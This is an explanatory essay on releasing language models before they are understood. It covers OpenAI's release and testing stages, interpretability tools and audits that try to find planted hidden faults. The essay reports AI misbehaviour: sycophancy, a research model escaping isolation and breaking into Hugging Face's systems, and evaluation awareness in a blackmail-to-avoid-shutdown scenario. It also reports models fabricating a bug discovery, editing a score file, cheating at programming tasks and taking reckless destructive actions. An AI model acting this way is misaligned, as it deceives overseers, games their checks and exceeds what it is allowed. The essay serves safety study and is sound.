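# Releasing large language models before they are understood: interpretability, safeguards and live testing on users

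## How a language model reaches the public

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one short piece at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. People use them to write, program, look things up and, increasingly, get advice about their lives.

Companies release large language models without being able to explain in detail how the models work. Safeguards are any measures that make harmful output or use less likely, such as trained refusal, a filter or an age check. Companies are still changing these safeguards when the public starts using the models, and they discover some faults only because users run into them. Whether this is a reasonable way to release a model depends a good deal on what happens between the end of training and the first public conversation.

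### Training, and what it leaves unexplained

Training begins with a huge body of text and a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Given a passage, the network computes a probability for every candidate for the next word or part of a word. The training software then adjusts the weights very slightly to raise the probability of the candidate that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which falls from 2.30 to 1.61 when the probability rises from 10% to 20%. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text, but it does not yet work well as an assistant.

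A second phase, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT in unusual detail. OpenAI wrote the post after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt several times and software scores the responses using a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

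The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In a simplified, invented example with two signals, a blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for being liked, while a pleasing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the blunt answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If accuracy counts for 40%, the pleasing answer wins by 0.78 to 0.66, and training pushes the model towards more answers like it, even if nobody decided that the model should please people.

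At the end of training, the developer has a record of the whole procedure and can read every weight in the model, but cannot explain what the weights do together. Listing the many billions of multiplications behind an answer would not help anyone understand why the model gave that answer and not another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, contrasted this with ordinary software, where a character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there. He borrowed a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, who says these systems are "grown more than they are built". The developer picks the general design, the kind of data and the training method, but nobody designs the mechanisms that form inside the model.

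Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, not only from its outputs. In behavioural evaluation, by contrast, testers give the model inputs and judge what it writes or does. None of the steps OpenAI listed in its 2025 account of how it releases a model involved examining the model's internal computations.

### The release sequence of May 2025

OpenAI described the first three of these steps as kinds of checks and did not specify their order. The test on users came after the safety checks.

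1. Offline evaluations. OpenAI ran the candidate model on standing sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. No user takes part, hence "offline". The company treated the scores as a stand-in for how useful people would find the model.
2. Hands-on expert testing. Staff who knew the intended behaviour well spent a long time talking to the model, looking for anything that the automated tests might miss. OpenAI's informal name for this was "vibe checks", and it admitted that taste came into it.
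3. Safety evaluations. These looked mostly at the direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and also at its answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide or health. For the most capable models OpenAI added tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
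4. A small A/B test, which is an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, at which of two answers people preferred side by side, and at patterns of use. (A common measure of this last sort across the industry is retention, the share of users who come back within a set time.)
5. Full rollout to everyone, which took two days for the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

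Only the safety evaluations included tests that OpenAI called blocking, and not every safety test was blocking. The company used its measurements of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set a firmer rule for severe risks, barring the release of a model that reached the "High" level of dangerous capability until the company had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. This is a release condition, which a developer must show it has met before it makes a model available. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

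The people in charge could still hold a model back because of a weak offline score or a tester's unease, but the process did not require them to. A required check could stop a model that would help a stranger build a weapon, but a model with a misleading or unhealthy manner in everyday conversation could pass all five steps if its scores and ratings were good.

OpenAI also documented its releases unevenly. For big launches it publishes a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for instance, OpenAI reported how the model handled difficult prompts for forbidden content. It published much less about updates to models already in use. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and conceded that its release notes for the April 2025 update contained too little information.

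### What OpenAI has changed since

In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough proxy or testers' judgement, and even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned to run an "alpha" phase with volunteers before some releases. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour, which is some evidence that it is acting on the promise.

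By June 2026 OpenAI had added a new kind of test, described in its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used this way, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then count how often the new replies go wrong. To check the method, OpenAI compared its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour with what happened after release, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or a little under 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse.

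Replay also helps with the problem that models can often tell a test from real use and may behave better in the test. When OpenAI had its GPT-5.2 model classify conversations as tests or real use, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic and nearly 100% of some traditional evaluations.

These are good results, though they come from OpenAI's study of its own method, and the company registered its forecasts in advance for only one of the models. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also replays conversations that people had with an older model, and people may use a more capable one differently. Outsiders get less accurate estimates. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data.

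The latest full sequence appears in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. OpenAI wrote it after one of its research models escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the sequence now has three stages, and a model moves from one to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

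During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an environment cut off from the internet, because it does not think training a model to behave well is currently enough on its own to prevent harm. Before employees may use the model in their ordinary work, it must pass tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions and how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, OpenAI runs a wider set of evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools, reviews alarms triggered by internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's risk assessments also draw on monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

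In 2025 OpenAI explained how it chooses an update for ChatGPT, and in 2026 it explained how it keeps a dangerous model under control. The new stages therefore surround the older product tests and do not clearly replace them.

Both accounts are also the company's description of itself, and outsiders can so far confirm only parts of the sequence. OpenAI has used outside evaluators since the launch of GPT-4. On 16 November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the arrangement was much narrower. Sydney Von Arx,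 who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

### Kinds of access

Deployment means making a model available for use, even if only to the developer's own staff. Internal deployment involves few people, but it can give the model broad access. 日本時事新聞 reported that a model used internally at OpenAI can access the internet, staff messages, and the company's source code and computing systems.

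Under limited access, a developer lets chosen outsiders use a model. McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that in June 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners first, with the US government approving customers one by one. This was a staged release, which starts with a small group and widens access as evidence comes in. Limited access can also be a lasting arrangement. OpenAI reserves some of its models' strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for vetted users, to keep attackers from using them. Limiting access has become a more pressing issue since September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached "Critical", the cyber capability level above "High", for the first time.

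With public access, anyone can open an account and use the model, but the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, add a filter overnight or roll back the model, replacing a released version with an earlier one. OpenAI's full rollback of the GPT-4o update took around 24 hours.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware, train it further, remove its trained refusals and pass it on. The developer's filters and monitoring are not included. If a fault turns up, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the existing copies, so it can keep a promise to fix problems after release only while it alone holds the weights.

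### Scale, and three questions

A fault can be too rare to show up in a very large test and still reach more than a hundred people every week. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Suppose each user sends one message a week, which is surely far too low. A fault that appears once in 200,000 messages, the rarest that OpenAI's replay method can be expected to measure, would then occur 6,000 times a week. A fault that appears once in ten million messages would occur 120 times a week, but a test of a million messages would have less than a 10% chance of producing even one example (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095).

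One open question about releasing models in this way is what a developer must know about a model before letting people use it. OpenAI has been moving towards stricter answers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should need structured safety documentation even to continue a major training run. On ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, it proposed requiring them to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the criteria for the first threshold would centre on whether people can still monitor the model, which falls well short of understanding it.

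An A/B test is an experiment on people. In medicine, a comparable experiment would normally require informed consent, meaning that participants freely agree to take part after learning the study's purpose and risks. Software companies routinely run A/B tests without asking for such consent. That may be harmless when they are testing the colour of a button, but less so when they are testing how a program talks to people who consult it about their health or marriage.

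How to count the harm that occurs before a fix depends partly on the detection lag, the time between the first harm from a fault and the developer's recognition of the fault. In the example above, each extra week of lag adds 6,000 cases of the more common fault. It also depends on how much of the harm is irreversible, meaning that no later fix, rollback or payment can undo it.

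## What interpretability tools can show before release

Before release, a developer can record every number inside a model at any point while it runs. Interpretability tools turn some of those numbers into statements that a person can check. Amodei gave an example that can illustrate all of the main tools. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model answers "Austin". The answer is the same whether the model first identified the state as Texas or simply learned an association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

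A model may refuse to take part in blackmail during a test because blackmail is wrong, or because the situation looks like a test. The difference matters for release decisions because only the first kind of refusal is likely to continue with real users.

### From Dallas to Austin, tool by tool

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each of its vectors contains 3,584 numbers. The vector after the last layer determines the scores for the next token. Interpretability tools mostly work on the vectors from earlier layers.

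To build a linear probe for Texas, a researcher collects some prompts that involve Texas and some that do not, and records the activation vector h for each at a chosen layer. A fitting procedure then finds a list of weights w and a constant b that make σ(w·h + b) close to 1 for the Texas prompts and close to 0 for the others. (w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.) If the probe also works on new prompts, that layer contains information about Texas. Probes take little compute, but each one covers a single concept chosen in advance. A probe can also pick up information that the model encodes but never uses, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

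Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples. Reading the numbers in a vector one at a time does not get far, because most of them respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. The model represents more concepts than it has numbers, which it can do because each concept is a pattern across many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features. In the standard version, the network computes

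f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂,

where f lists the strength of every feature, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h from the features. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose λ is 0.1. A description with three features, a total strength of 5 and an error of 0.4 has a loss of 0.9. A description with forty features, a total strength of 12 and an error of 0.1 has a loss of 1.3, so training favors the shorter description even though it is less accurate.

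The penalty has side effects. One is that it makes every feature's strength come out too low. If a single feature has true strength x, the value of f that minimises (x − f)² + λf is x − λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 is set to zero. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presents a modified design intended to reduce these side effects.

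After training, someone still has to work out what each feature stands for (Texas, for example), usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

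In circuit tracing, a researcher takes one prompt, estimates how much each active feature contributes to the features that become active later, and draws the largest contributions as a graph. In Amodei's example, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature through a circuit for "located within", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". This suggests that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But the graph covers only one prompt, and when Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found, by hand, a small number of the millions of circuits it expected to exist.

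Researchers can test such an explanation by steering the model, which means replacing h with h + αv, where v is the direction for a concept and α sets how strongly to add it (or, if negative, to remove it). Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In the Dallas case, a researcher would replace Texas with California and check whether the answer changed to Sacramento. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran an equivalent test with a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

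The remaining tools turn a vector into words. The oldest and simplest, the logit lens, takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it, as if the later layers did not exist. If "Texas" comes out near the top, the model was probably representing Texas at that point. The method works badly in early layers, which encode information differently from the last one. Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. Over a thousand prompts, they measure how a small change in the vector at a given layer affects the final vectors at the same token and later ones, and they average the results into one matrix J. The readout is then

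softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the model's own conversion from final vectors to token scores, norm is a rescaling step and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of single tokens that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, so the method does not depend on access to Claude.

Other methods produce whole sentences. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activation vectors. A natural-language autoencoder describes a vector in words, then tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Both methods can express relations such as "Dallas is in Texas", which a list of single words cannot. But they take more compute to run and may describe things that are not in the activations.

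### Information, use and repair

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, a task developers need to do anyway. They wanted to detect these requests even when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples from a version of Google's Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

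An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new examples. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new examples. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ than on the original vector h, so the reconstruction had probably lost relevant information. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results on several other tasks, where simple methods did as well as sparse autoencoders.

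This comparison suits probes, because harmful requests are a familiar category with thousands of labelled examples. Before a release, developers also worry about faults that nobody has thought to label, and they cannot train a probe for those. Smith and colleagues still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Their autoencoders revealed formatting quirks in the training data that a probe could have used as a shortcut, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

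Finding a problem inside a model is also easier than correcting it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%) in its written answers. A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%. The paper subtracts the first percentage from the second and reports a 53-point gap "between what the model knows and what it does".

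That subtraction mixes two measures. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one. The model's 45.1% is the share of hazards it flagged. A detector that ranks cases very well can still miss many hazards if its alarm threshold is too high. The 45.1% also came from scoring the written answers by keywords, and a refined version of that scoring raised it to 72.9%.

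The probe's task may also have been easy. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that only told the doctor's writing from the patients' would score about 83%. There is probably still a gap between what Qwen represents and what it writes, but these numbers are not enough to measure it.

The attempts at repair do not depend on this comparison. The best steering method fixed 19 of Qwen's 79 missed hazards and made 4 of its 65 correct answers wrong. At a more moderate strength, it fixed 5 missed hazards and made 5 correct answers wrong. Amplifying the 20 autoencoder features most associated with hazards changed no verdicts. Basu and colleagues had trained that autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, so a better one might do more. They suggest using a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person,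 which fits Smith and colleagues' good results with probes.

A readout can also fail to show information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the length of each line. On 11 passages, the model broke the lines in roughly the right places, but the Jacobian lens showed almost no numbers. When the researchers asked the model directly for the line length, numbers appeared in the readout. In one passage, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not change where it broke its lines.

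The model must therefore have been tracking the length in a part of its activations that the lens does not read. The part it does read accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens could also miss a harmful behaviour if training had reinforced it until it was automatic.

### Searching for planted faults

The direct way to test an inspection is to put a fault into a model and see whether inspectors find it. In a 2025 Anthropic test, one team trained a model to believe that the software that scores answers during training had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four other teams then tried to work out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded,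 and Amodei reported that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but a sample this small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Unlike people inspecting a new model, the teams also knew there was something to find.

Gurnee and colleagues later tried the Jacobian lens on the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even on innocuous questions such as 17 times 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective, and the logit lens did not show them in the model that had it. However, the researchers already knew to look for these two words. Someone who did not would have had to notice them among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

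*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, agreement with users who are wrong, and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the model and use one extra tool. It then had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

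| What the agent could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

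The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. Steering models towards honesty made the results worse because they often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these false confessions. On the easiest group of models, the five tools that use internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. No tool helped much with the hardest group, where the average success rate was 22.2%.

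Results were better in some individual cases. In one version of the model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though three other tools reached 14 or 15. The weak results are partly due to the agent, Haiku 4.5, which sometimes had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor might do better with the same tools.

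Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop in ordinary training. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model whose faults developed in a way somewhat closer to ordinary training. Its makers trained it first on documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in longer programming tasks.

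On 40 ordinary programming requests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the answer. The signal was weaker but still present after safety training, and a clean comparison model showed almost none. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed no signal in any version of the model, so an inspector who tested only everyday conversation would have found nothing wrong.

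### Interpretability in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic already uses these methods on models it is about to release. Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because this can affect how the model behaves. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it remarked in its reasoning that this was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from the model's activations, the remarks fell to 3% of runs and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

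The model therefore got a perfect score in the ordinary test partly because it recognised the test. Recognition was not the only reason, since the model still declined in 93% of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds.

Anthropic ran similar checks for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to the card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse outside tests. Or suspicion that a request is staged might be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would have the same suspicion with real users. Suppression alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it removes the suspicion in both cases.

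*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, explains that Anthropic also looked for awareness that Claude Mythos Preview did not put into words. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and found features including ones it labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In April 2026 it repeated such checks for Opus 4.7. When it suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour reportedly rose more than in any earlier model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model. In the later system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive.

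These findings concern faults that nobody planted, as do several cases from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, which Gurnee and colleagues examined with the Jacobian lens. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception. In another case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file containing the scores instead.

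Such readouts help distinguish deliberate fabrication from an honest mistake, and the two need different corrections. But the misconduct in these cases was already in the transcripts. The cases therefore show that the lens can help explain a fault once someone has a suspicious transcript, but not how often it would lead an inspector to a fault that testing had missed.

### What a clean scan is worth

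Suppose a developer scans every candidate model before release, and each scan either raises an alarm or clears the model. Suppose also that 2% of candidates have a serious hidden fault and that 5% of sound models set off a false alarm. Of 1,000 candidates, 20 are faulty and 980 are sound. The scan clears 931 of the sound models and raises false alarms on the other 49. The number of faulty models it clears depends on its catch rate, which is the share of faulty models it detects.

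| Catch rate | Faulty models that come out clean | Chance that a clean model is faulty | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 10 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 22% | about 16 | 1.6% | 8% |

Without a scan, the risk is 2%. A clean result from an excellent scan cuts that to about a twentieth, but a clean result from a scan that catches half of all faults only cuts it by about half. The 22% in the last row is the average success rate on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, and it may be too high because the agent had ten guesses. Even with the excellent scan, most alarms are false, so a developer would need a way to check them.

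The starting risk matters just as much. If 20% of candidates were faulty, a candidate that passed the 50% scan would still have an almost 12% chance of being faulty.

Repeating a scan helps only if the second scan can catch what the first one missed. Two independent scans that each catch 50% of faults would together catch 75%. But two scans with the Jacobian lens would probably both miss a behaviour computed outside the part of the activations that the lens reads, as line counting is in Sonnet 4.5. Combining the lens with a very different method, such as the outside tools in *AuditBench*, is more likely to catch such a behaviour.

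None of these experiments measured any of the three rates on unplanted faults. The 2% is an assumption. The success rates of the blind exercise and *AuditBench* come from planted faults, and the cases from Opus 4.6 don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other faults the model had. *AuditBench* could not measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a sound model, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues got few or no alarms from their comparison models, but they were checking for words chosen with a particular fault in mind. An open-ended search would probably raise more false alarms.

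Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". A scan that caught slightly more than half of all problems might satisfy that wording, but a model that passed it would still carry nearly half the original risk. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues called the Jacobian lens a useful addition to the auditing toolkit, but were not comfortable claiming that monitoring with it would be sufficient.

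Developers could test auditors on models whose faults were discovered only after release. OpenAI, for example, could give auditors the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and several versions that caused no trouble, without telling them which was which. With enough models of both kinds, developers could estimate how often auditors catch faults that nobody planted and how often they raise false alarms.

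## Should release wait until a model is understood?

Nobody can yet inspect a large language model well enough to show that it has no serious hidden fault. One view is that developers should therefore withhold their models until somebody can.

1. Tests of behaviour cannot rule out faults that appear only outside tests.
2. Inspection of a model's internals could rule them out.
3. The harm from such a fault grows with the model's abilities and with the number of people it reaches.
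4. Developers should therefore not release a model until they can inspect it well enough.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that adequate inspection will arrive if developers wait for it and that waiting does less harm than the faults would. Someone can therefore accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Amodei, whose April 2025 essay contains all three premises, comes close to rejecting it.

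### What Amodei asks for

Amodei compares asking a model questions to detect deceit with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answers may tell you something, but you would not rely on them. He hopes instead for a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a model's tendency to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" were possible as soon as 2026 or 2027. Such systems would act with so much autonomy that he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

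In that sentence, Amodei objects only to total ignorance about very powerful systems, which do not include the chatbots of 2025. He adds that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, because every advance makes some faults easier to find.

He also opposes a law requiring companies to scan their models, "at least at this stage", because the practice is so immature that nobody knows what the law should require. He wants governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. To gain time, he proposes restricting exports of advanced chips to China. If democracies then had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

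This plan looks tight on his own dates. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. If the powerful systems arrive in 2026 or 2027, the scan would come three to nine years after them, and a lead of one or two years would not cover that gap. The gap would be smaller if the systems arrive later or if a partial scan is good enough.

Amodei doubts that companies would slow down, even within democracies, because so much money is involved. He compares the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thinks compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of that evidence. So the research may have to produce that evidence before anyone agrees to wait for models to be understood.

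In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) take a stricter position, calling internal transparency "not optional but a basic requirement" for building systems that behave in line with human goals. They argue that training a model on people's ratings improves what it writes but may leave unsafe or deceptive reasoning in place. They want developers to design models for inspection from the start, with separable components and permanent records that let an auditor trace a decision through the model. Certifiers, insurers and corporate customers could then require such evidence even where the law does not.

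Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that inspection at this level takes a great deal of expert labour and does not yet scale to the most capable models, and that designing models for it may make them less capable. They also warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive stories about a model that fail under scrutiny and give an auditor false confidence. If their requirement were a condition of release, it would currently keep every leading model off the market, though they do not say so.

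In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company, calls it "deeply irresponsible" not to understand the most important technology of our time. But he asks for more research and investment, not a halt to releases. His company stands to gain from that investment.

### How much tests of behaviour can rule out

More testing will eventually find a rare fault, but it may never find one that disappears whenever the model recognises a test. OpenAI accepts the general point that testing can miss faults. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

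The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more the results are distorted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, Anthropic's probe indicated that Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested between 8% and 17% of the time. A model might misbehave in 10 of every 1,000 real situations but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 17% of tests, testers will see about 8 cases per 1,000 instead of 10, which is a tolerable error.

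However, test recognition varies by scenario. In the staged blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned being in a test in 71% of runs, and at that rate testers would see only about 3 cases per 1,000. The situations that worry people most are hard to stage convincingly because they are dramatic and unusual.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks testers have options that this argument leaves out. They can edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that the situation is real. They can question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, since the copies cannot coordinate their answers. They can also set traps that tempt a model to reveal its aims, or train a copy to be more forthcoming. These methods make it harder for a model to hide something, but they do not prove that nothing is hidden. Nanda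 does not claim they do, so the first premise stands.

### Would inspection do better?

Nanda's main objection is to the second premise. He once believed interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he now thinks he was holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability also fails. An inspector who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and even an inspector who understood 99% of a model would have to worry about the rest. The catch rates researchers have measured so far are no reason for Nanda to change his mind.

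Nanda's objection removes a reason to wait for interpretability specifically, but it does not make release safe. He sees no dependable safeguard of either kind for systems far more capable than people. He describes three choices: not building such systems, hoping that somewhat weaker AI systems discover better methods first, or releasing them and accepting the risk. For the powerful but less extreme systems that would come earlier, he recommends combining imperfect checks, including interpretability.

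In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic interpretability will ever deliver what its supporters expect. This research tries to explain a model's behaviour through specific components and the connections between them. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes perhaps a kilobyte, a compression of at least a billion to one. If such a short description captured the model's behaviour, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. The description will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

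They also think the field has a poor record:

- Saliency maps claim to show which parts of an image a model relied on. In a 2020 test, the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence. On a different set of texts, it responded to other kinds.
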